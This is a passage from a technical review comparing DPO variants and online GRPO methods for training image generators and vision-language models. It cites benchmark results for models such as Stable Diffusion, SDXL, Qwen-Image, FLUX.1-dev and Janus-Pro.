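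| Training | SD 1.5, PickScore | SD 1.5, CLIP score | SDXL, PickScore | SDXL, CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.57 | 32.58 | 22.10 | 35.86 |
| Supervised | 21.10 | 33.75 | 21.48 | 35.67 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 20.91 | 33.19 | 22.57 | 37.30 |
| SUDO | 21.23 | 34.79 | 22.34 | 37.53 |

The random images worked much better than damaged copies of the preferred image. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, blurred copies gave a PickScore of 20.80 and copies with two squares swapped gave 20.85, both worse than supervised training. A model can reject a blurred image without using the prompt. But a random image may be the preferred image for another prompt in the data, so the model has to learn which image goes with which prompt. The balanced pairs of dog photographs follow the same principle, with the roles of prompt and image reversed.

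SUDO's results also show that on-policy pairs aren't essential for improving an image generator, since neither image in its pairs for Stable Diffusion 1.5 came from that model. Lu and colleagues use the model's own images in PNAPO, but they also change so much else that we can't tell how much those images help.

### Training without a reference model

*Margin-aware Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models without Reference* (Hong, Paul and colleagues, 2024) attributes some of DPO's failures on images to the reference model. If that model assigns the preferred image a much lower likelihood than the rejected one, the DPO loss can become small while the trained model still ranks the rejected image higher. If it already assigns the preferred image a much higher likelihood, there is little left to learn.

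To test this, they had SDXL generate pairs of images with different instructions added to the prompts. In the Pick-Style dataset, the preferred images are cartoons or pixel art and the rejected ones look realistic. In Pick-Safety, the rejected images are sexual and the preferred ones are not. The training prompts leave out the added instructions. SDXL made every image, but it would rarely draw pixel art unless asked, so even a model's own outputs can be off-policy when training pairs them with a different prompt.

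Their method, MaPO, drops the reference model and combines two terms. One is the ordinary denoising error on the preferred image. The other widens the gap between the two images' scores, where an image with weighted denoising error $E$ has the score

$$\phi = \frac{E}{e^{E}-1}.$$

The score is close to 1 when the error is near 0, 0.58 when the error is 1, and 0.16 when it is 3. The curve flattens as the error grows, so each further increase in the rejected image's error brings less benefit.

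With GPT-4o as the judge, MaPO won at least 73% of comparisons with Diffusion-DPO and supervised training on these datasets. Results on Pick-a-Pic are mixed. Hong and colleagues' MaPO model took 14.5% less time to train than Diffusion-DPO and ranked 7th on the public Imgsys leaderboard, where Diffusion-DPO ranked 20th. But when Kang and colleagues compared the released SDXL models, MaPO beat the original in 60.2% of automatic comparisons, while Diffusion-DPO beat it in 65.1%. MaPO was well ahead of Diffusion-DPO on the aesthetic score but behind on the other four. In Li and colleagues' tests on Pick-a-Pic prompts, MaPO barely raised SDXL's PickScore, from 22.29 to 22.32, while Diffusion-DPO raised it to 22.71. Dropping the reference model evidently helps most when the preferred style is far from the model's usual one.

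### Moving the reference model

A less drastic option is to periodically update the reference model to match the model being trained. When Kang and colleagues did this every 32 training steps, Stable Diffusion 1.5 soon stopped producing plausible images. They then limited how far the reference model could move. At each update, they compared its denoising errors with those of the original model on a few preferred images, and froze it once the difference passed a threshold.

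With this limit, the average win rate against the original model rose from 69.4% to 76.8%, which is most of the gain from the full method. Reducing beta from 5,000 to 1,000 should also let the model move further, but it raised the win rate only to 69.5%. Kang and colleagues attribute the benefit of moving the reference to better exploration, but that explanation is incomplete because the model generates no new images during training and learns from the same pairs either way.

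Li and colleagues update the reference model at every step in Linear-DPO, but only slightly:

$$\theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow \gamma\,\theta_{\text{ref}} + (1-\gamma)\,\theta.$$

Results were worse than with a fixed reference when $\gamma$ was 0.9 or 0.99, which averages over roughly the last 10 or 100 steps. A value of 0.995, which averages over roughly the last 200 steps, worked best.

### What remains of the original objective

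Changing the reference model changes the objective. In the earlier example of two equally likely answers with rewards of 0.1 and 0, the best model with beta at 1 writes the first answer 52.5% of the time. If each round's best model becomes the reference for the next round, that share rises to 73% after ten complete rounds, the same as after a single round with beta at 0.1, and to 99.995% after 100 rounds. In general, $k$ complete rounds are equivalent to one round with beta divided by $k$, so the penalty for leaving the original model shrinks towards zero as rounds are added.

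Chen and colleagues prove a similar result for repeated training in which the model's answers also supply the next round of pairs. They mainly analyse IPO, a relative of DPO with a squared loss, and find the same behaviour in DPO. If the reference model is fully updated to match the trained one, and people's preferences form a consistent, sufficiently strong ranking, the model ends up putting all its probability on the top answer. If preferences form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, the model can swing between answers indefinitely.

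Keeping part of the reference fixed prevents total collapse. Suppose rewards are constant and the reference's log-probabilities are a weighted average, nine tenths from the current model and one tenth from the original. Training then converges to the same model as it would with a fixed reference and a tenth of the beta. Kang and colleagues' threshold also limits how far the reference can drift. Linear-DPO has no such limit, so it relies on training ending before the reference drifts too far.

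Dropping the reference model changes the objective in another way. Deleting it from the DPO loss is equivalent to using a reference that gives every output the same probability. The penalty would then pull a language model towards random strings of tokens and an image generator towards random noise, so the derivation no longer explains why the trained model should keep producing sensible outputs. MaPO is further from the derivation because its scores aren't log-likelihoods. Its denoising term instead trains the model to reproduce the preferred images, which is useful only if those images are good.

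In practice, starting with a good model and changing it slowly does much to keep it from moving too far. When Kang and colleagues raised the learning rate fivefold, Stable Diffusion 1.5 collapsed even with a fixed reference, and its average win rate against the original model fell to 24.4%.

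## Offline pairs and online reinforcement learning in current systems

DPO learns from pairs that developers collect before training, so the model gets no feedback on the outputs it would produce later. Online reinforcement learning generates new outputs throughout training and scores each one, which takes more compute and requires an automatic scorer. Developers of recent image generators often use both methods, one after the other.

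### Qwen-Image: DPO first, then GRPO

Qwen-Image is a flow-matching generator with 20 billion parameters. After supervised training on carefully selected images, its developers used DPO for a larger stage and then GRPO for a small final refinement. In the *Qwen-Image Technical Report*, the Qwen Team (2025) explain that they divided the training this way because DPO is computationally efficient and scales well, since the preferences already exist, whereas GRPO has to generate images during training and score them with a reward model.

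For the DPO data, the model generated several images for each prompt from different starting noise, and human annotators picked the best and the worst. They could also mark the whole set unsatisfactory, which avoids rewarding the least bad of several failures. Some prompts came with a reference image. If the model's attempts differed greatly from it, the annotators marked the worst attempt as the rejected output, and the reference image could serve as the preferred one. Such a pair combines an off-policy preferred output with a mistake the model made itself.

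The loss is the flow-matching form of Diffusion-DPO, with a uniformly drawn timestep and the same $\beta$ at every noise level.

DPO and GRPO together raised Qwen-Image's GenEval score from 0.87 to 0.91. The largest gain was in positioning objects, from 0.76 to 0.87, while counting rose from 0.89 to 0.93. The comparison covers both stages at once, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from DPO.

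### NextStep-1 and other recent generators

NextStep-1, a 14-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company StepFun, uses DPO as its final training stage. Like Janus-Pro, it generates an image patch by patch in a fixed order, but it represents each patch as continuous numbers instead of a codebook entry. A small flow-matching network produces those numbers, so the model has no exact likelihood even though it generates patches in sequence. Its developers therefore modelled their loss on Diffusion-DPO.

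In *NextStep-1*, the NextStep-Team (2025) had the model generate 16 images for each of about 20,000 prompts and ranked them with the reward model ImageReward. The team picked the preferred image at random from the top four and the rejected image at random from the other 12. The two were eight places apart on average, whereas the best and worst images would have been 15 apart. The team built a second set of pairs the same way, but had the model write a detailed plan for the image before generating it. DPO training took only 300 steps, after 10,000 steps of supervised training.

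Qwen-Image's combination of methods appears to be the more common one. In their June 2026 roadmap for visual generation, Wu and colleagues examined ten technical reports on image generators from the previous year and concluded that developers had settled on DPO plus GRPO. They found much less agreement on the online part, for which developers used at least seven variants. Qwen-Image and JoyAI-Image use Flow-GRPO, for example, while HunyuanImage 3.0 uses MixGRPO and SRPO. FireRed-Image-Edit and JoyAI-Image also use DiffusionNFT, which learns from scores for single images and needs no pairs.

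Such reports show which methods developers find workable at scale. To judge what each method contributes, we need experiments that change one thing at a time. Knowing what the online stage does helps with those experiments.

### What online training adds to flow matching

GRPO draws a group of images for one prompt and scores each with a reward $r_i$. An image's advantage is its reward relative to the rest of the group:

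$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

Suppose the prompt asks for two dogs and the model draws four images, showing two, three, three and four dogs. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) scores counting as one minus the relative error, so the rewards are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the steps that led to the first image more likely and those that led to the last one less likely. The middle two have no effect. DPO would use the same two images if the best and worst were chosen as its preference pair. The main difference is that GRPO then draws a new group from the updated model, so once the model stops drawing four dogs, it trains on the errors that remain.

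GRPO needs a probability for each generation step, which an ordinary flow-matching model can't provide because it generates images deterministically from the starting noise. Liu and colleagues' Flow-GRPO therefore adds fresh noise during generation when it produces its training images. Li and colleagues later used the same random process, but only to derive their DPO loss. The added noise also lets Flow-GRPO explore more widely than it could by varying the starting noise alone.

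With too little noise, the reward rose slowly, and with too much, the images were so poor that they earned no reward and training failed.

Generating images is the most compute-intensive part of training. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the model in these experiments, normally takes 40 steps per image. Liu and colleagues used 10 steps during training and 40 for testing, which made training more than four times as fast without lowering the final reward. Even with 10 steps, a group of 16 images would take 160 network passes before any learning begins.

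Flow-GRPO raised the model's GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.95, and its accuracy at writing requested text on a sign from 59% to 92%. A high GenEval score was to be expected, because the training reward for that task was GenEval's own scoring method, applied to prompts kept separate from the test. Two further tests show that the model learned more than the particular prompts. On 20 kinds of object not seen in this training, its score rose from 0.64 to 0.90. After training on groups of two to four objects, its accuracy with five or six rose from 13% to 48%.

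The same experiments show how a model can exploit its reward. Without a penalty for moving away from the original model, Flow-GRPO still reached 0.95 on GenEval, but an automatic measure of image quality on other prompts fell from 4.07 to 2.77. With the penalty, it fell only to 4.01. When PickScore was the reward, leaving out the penalty did not lower the quality scores, but the model produced nearly identical pictures from different starting noise. The penalty prevented this but made training take longer. Liu and colleagues found that stopping early was not an adequate substitute for the penalty.

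Online training doesn't solve the problem of a single judgement for a whole image either. Standard Flow-GRPO gives every denoising step the same advantage, whether the step determined the number of dogs or the texture of their fur. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, count more than 200 papers on such methods since mid-2025, many of them about this problem. One remedy they describe, DenseGRPO, predicts the finished image at each step and rewards the step for how much it improved that prediction.

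### V-GRPO: denoising errors in an online method

The random route is a way of assigning probabilities to steps, but an online method can avoid it by using the same substitute as Diffusion-DPO. Wang, Mao and Yeung-Levy (2026), in *V-GRPO*, treat the generation of an image as a single action and estimate its change in probability from denoising errors. With $L(x_0)$ for an image's weighted denoising error, the ratio of its new probability to its old one becomes

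$$\rho(x_0) = \exp\big(L_{\text{old}}(x_0) - L_\theta(x_0)\big).$$

The logarithm of this ratio corresponds to the log-ratio in Diffusion-DPO, except that the model that generated the images replaces the reference model. Because the update no longer depends on individual generation steps, V-GRPO can use a fast sampler that adds no randomness.

Earlier attempts to use the ELBO in online training of image generators had done poorly, which Wang and colleagues attribute more to noisy estimates than to the bound itself. The denoising error varies greatly with the timestep, so if one image in a group gets an easy timestep and another a hard one, the difference between their estimates is a poor measure of how the images differ. V-GRPO therefore uses the same timesteps and noise for every image in a group, spreads the timesteps evenly over the range, and rescales each error by its typical size. It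 would be just as simple to share timesteps and noise between the two images in a DPO pair and to spread the timesteps evenly, and some versions of Diffusion-DPO already share the noise.

On FLUX.1-dev, training was unstable without these measures. Using all three reduced the variation in estimates within a group, relative to their average, from 0.170 to 0.038. Each image needed four combinations of timestep and noise. Training did not converge with two, and eight brought little further improvement. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, leaving out any one measure made little difference.

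| Model and training | Training steps | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, none | – | 1.25 |
| MixGRPO | 300 | 1.41 |
| V-GRPO | 150 | 1.42 |
| V-GRPO | 300 | 1.45 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, none | – | 0.95 |
| DiffusionNFT | 1,700 | 1.71 |
| V-GRPO | 580 | 1.71 |

The FLUX.1-dev figures average scores from the four reward models that V-GRPO trained on, so they show faster optimisation but not necessarily better pictures. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, three of the eight scores were not training rewards, and V-GRPO beat DiffusionNFT on two of those three. Its GenEval score was slightly lower than DiffusionNFT's, at 0.91 against 0.94.

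These results matter for DPO because they show that denoising errors can guide training well when the estimates are steady and the images are newly generated. The gap between the ELBO and the likelihood may also cause less trouble here, since the model trains on images it has just made. But V-GRPO doesn't include a run on fixed pairs, so its results don't separate the benefit of new images from that of better estimates.

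### A direct comparison on Janus-Pro

The closest comparison of DPO and GRPO for image generation comes from Tong and colleagues, who trained Janus-Pro with both methods. The GRPO runs used the same T2I-CompBench prompts, reward models and number of images per prompt as the DPO runs, but generated the images during training instead of in advance. The team used GenEval to test whether the gains carried over to prompts of a different kind.

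| Source of the reward | T2I-CompBench, DPO | T2I-CompBench, GRPO | GenEval, DPO | GenEval, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 38.6 | 38.6 | 78.0 | 78.0 |
| HPS | 53.9 | 50.5 | 77.3 | 79.2 |
| ImageReward | 55.7 | 49.8 | 77.7 | 79.3 |
| UnifiedReward | 53.9 | 48.0 | 80.0 | 81.0 |
| T2I-CompBench's own tools | 57.8 | 50.0 | 78.9 | 79.4 |

DPO scored 3 to 8 points higher than GRPO on familiar prompts, and GRPO scored 0.6 to 1.9 points higher on unfamiliar ones. The choice of reward model also affected DPO's GenEval score more than GRPO's. With two of the four reward models, DPO scored slightly below the untrained model on GenEval, while GRPO scored above it with all four.

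GRPO probably did worse than DPO in-domain because it had so little training. It reached only 50.0, against 57.8 for DPO, even though its reward came from the benchmark's own scoring tools and it was therefore directly optimising the reported score. If it had got the most out of that reward, it should not have fallen so far behind. By comparison, Flow-GRPO's best GenEval result took more than 5,000 training steps, according to the figures in *V-GRPO*. Liu and colleagues report that Flow-GRPO beats a flow-matching version of DPO by a large margin, even when DPO gets fresh pairs during training. The two findings are consistent if DPO learns faster on a small training budget and online training achieves more on a large one, but they come from different kinds of generator, so the budget may not be the only reason.

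Tong and colleagues also found that DPO was no faster than GRPO overall. With HPS as the reward model, DPO took 2.99 hours on their machines and GRPO took 2.92. Of DPO's total, generating the images took 1.51 hours, scoring them 0.83, and training only 0.67. DPO saves time when developers already have the pairs or reuse them. Repeating a DPO run on the same pairs with a different beta would take another 0.67 hours, compared with 2.92 for repeating the GRPO run.

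Drawing more images per prompt gave mixed results:

| Images per prompt (HPS) | T2I-CompBench, DPO | T2I-CompBench, GRPO | GenEval, DPO | GenEval, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53.9 | 50.5 | 77.3 | 79.2 |
| 8 | 55.2 | 51.1 | 79.2 | 80.3 |
| 12 | 54.4 | 51.9 | 77.8 | 79.0 |
| 16 | 52.9 | 52.0 | 75.3 | 78.5 |

For DPO, eight images were better than four, but 16 were worse than four on both tests. Tong and colleagues attribute the decline to bias in the selected pairs. The top image of 16 is more likely than the top image of four to owe its score to a quirk of HPS. StepFun's rule for NextStep-1, which picks at random from the top four, should reduce this risk, although nobody has compared the two rules on the same model.

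Training on fresh pairs helped DPO only a little. After three further rounds, each with new images and an updated reference model, its T2I-CompBench score rose from 53.9 to 55.3. Its GenEval score peaked at 78.2 after two rounds and then fell to 77.5. So a model can specialise in its training prompts even when the pairs are regularly updated.

### DPO against supervised training in vision-language models

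For VLMs, the best-controlled comparison is between DPO and supervised training. In *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*, Song, Yun and colleagues (2026) note that DPO has become the most common method in research on preference training for VLMs. They built VLMs from Qwen2.5 language models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and SigLIP2 image encoders of 86 million to 1 billion. After the same initial training on images and text, each model received either DPO or supervised training on the same 20,000 examples. Supervised training used only the preferred answers.

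The examples came from the data for mixed preference optimisation (MPO), a method from the developers of the InternVL series of VLMs. MPO combines the DPO loss with supervised training on the preferred answer and a term that scores each answer on its own. Song and colleagues applied plain DPO to the examples instead.

DPO did better than supervised training, mostly on questions that require close attention to the image. With one mid-sized encoder, it led by 4.2 percentage points on reading text and charts and by 2.4 points on other visual tasks. On questions that depend mainly on knowledge, it led by only about 0.3 points. DPO also needed far less data. With a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, 3,000 preference pairs gave an average score of 60.4%, while 40,000 supervised examples gave 59.5%.

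These results contrast with the evidence that models can learn from DPO without using the image. Learning to prefer certain wordings whatever the image shows would hardly improve a model's ability to read charts. The choice of data may explain the difference, as may Song and colleagues' decision to train the image encoder along with the rest of the model. If developers freeze the encoder, preference training can change how the language model uses visual information but not what the encoder extracts.

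To check whether the encoder had improved, the researchers detached it and trained a simple classifier on its output to recognise objects in ImageNet photographs. Encoders from the DPO models were up to about 2 points more accurate than those from the supervised models, and were also better at locating objects. When the researchers traced the training signal back to the image, the DPO signal was more concentrated on the regions relevant to the question than the supervised signal was. This is probably because two answers often share most of their content, so contrasting them cancels the shared content and leaves the details that differ.

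In a further test, they froze the improved encoders and connected them to a new language model. The table shows average scores over 16 benchmarks.

| Encoder | Original | With supervised training | With DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, 400 million parameters | 50.9 | 52.2 | 53.2 |
| SigLIP2, 400 million parameters | 52.4 | 54.6 | 55.6 |
| SigLIP2, 1 billion parameters | 53.9 | 55.4 | 56.7 |

Both kinds of improved encoder had also received the initial training on 3 million examples. More than half of the total gain appeared without DPO, and DPO added another 1.0 to 1.3 points. The smaller SigLIP2 encoder trained with DPO still beat the original encoder with 2.5 times as many parameters.

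The comparison slightly favours DPO, because DPO learns from two answers to each question, while supervised training learns from one. Song and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest finding a way to include the rejected answers in supervised training.

On the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, GRPO averaged 65.9%, against 62.8% for supervised training, and the largest gain was again on text and charts. The vision encoder improved about as much as in the DPO experiments. This suggests that the benefit comes from comparing better and worse answers, whether they are collected beforehand or generated during training. The results don't show whether DPO or GRPO is better for VLMs, because the models and training data differed.

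### When each method makes sense

DPO's clearest advantage is that it can learn directly from people's choices. Qwen-Image's annotators could compare images at their own pace, and the developers could reuse those comparisons in any number of training runs. In an online method, thousands of new images need scores before training can continue, so a reward model has to score them instead of annotators. It is therefore sensible to use human choices in a large offline stage and an automatic reward in a short online one.

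Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) chose DPO for a related reason in *POET*, which trains a language model to rewrite short prompts in more detail and leaves the image generator unchanged. A VLM compares the resulting images in pairs, and DPO then trains the language model to favour the prompt whose image did best. They argue that GRPO works best with a reliable numerical reward, whereas comparisons are more dependable than separate scores. However, POET adds up the wins and losses to score each prompt, and GRPO could use that score as a reward, which weakens the argument. Their approach is still convenient because DPO trains on text, so the likelihood is exact. POET raised FLUX.1-dev's GenEval score from 0.70 to 0.79.

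Online training is most attractive when a program can check the result, such as the number of objects or the spelling on a sign. It keeps producing examples of the errors that remain late in training, which may be rare in a fixed dataset. This advantage matters less for aesthetic quality, where the judge is a model whose scores may not match people's preferences.

A flawed reward model can misdirect training in both methods, as the inpainting experiments with HPSv2 and PickScore showed for DPO, but the danger is greater online. With fixed pairs, the reward model scores only images from before training, so its mistakes are limited to those images. In online training, the reward model keeps scoring new images and the generator moves towards whatever scores well, so the generator can exploit weaknesses that the original images never exposed. Flow-GRPO's penalty reduced this problem, but Liu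 and colleagues still saw the model exploit the reward on some prompts.

### Conclusions from older models

Much of the research on DPO still uses models well behind those developers now release. Among the methods from 2026, ToPO and Poly-DPO were tested mainly on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, while PEA-DPO, HII-DPO and UE-DPO reported their main results on LLaVA-1.5, which dates from 2023. Researchers have good reasons to use these older models, which are small, have public weights and allow comparison with earlier results, but the errors they make are no longer typical of current models.

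| Model | Year | GenEval, overall | Counting | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| SDXL | 2023 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 2024 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Qwen-Image, before DPO and GRPO | 2025 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.76 |

A method that improves counting in Stable Diffusion 1.5 may be correcting a weakness that Qwen-Image no longer has, thanks to better data and a larger network. Gains already shrink between the two older generators, with Poly-DPO's lead over Diffusion-DPO on GenEval about a third as large on SDXL as on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Among VLMs, mDPO's advantage over plain DPO also disappeared on the newer Qwen2.5-VL.

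A finding on an older model can even reverse on a newer one. Supervised training on the preferred images in Pick-a-Pic improves Stable Diffusion 1.5 but harms SDXL, and nearly all of those images would be worse than what a current generator produces. A comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.5 therefore makes imitating the preferred images look more useful than it would be for a new model, and may make methods that learn mainly from the difference between the two images in a pair look less useful.

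Findings about the mathematics of the loss are less likely to go out of date. The partition function cancels, or fails to cancel, in the same way for any model, and a step that raises the error on both images can occur in a network of any size. Diffusion-SDPO's safe weight prevented FLUX.1-dev from collapsing at a high learning rate, which is some evidence of this. Researchers still have to measure how often such problems arise, and how much a remedy helps, on each generation of models. Flow-GRPO and V-GRPO used newer generators than most DPO papers, but Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1-dev both date from 2024. Qwen-Image had only 13 points left to gain, so it could not match Flow-GRPO's 32-point gain.
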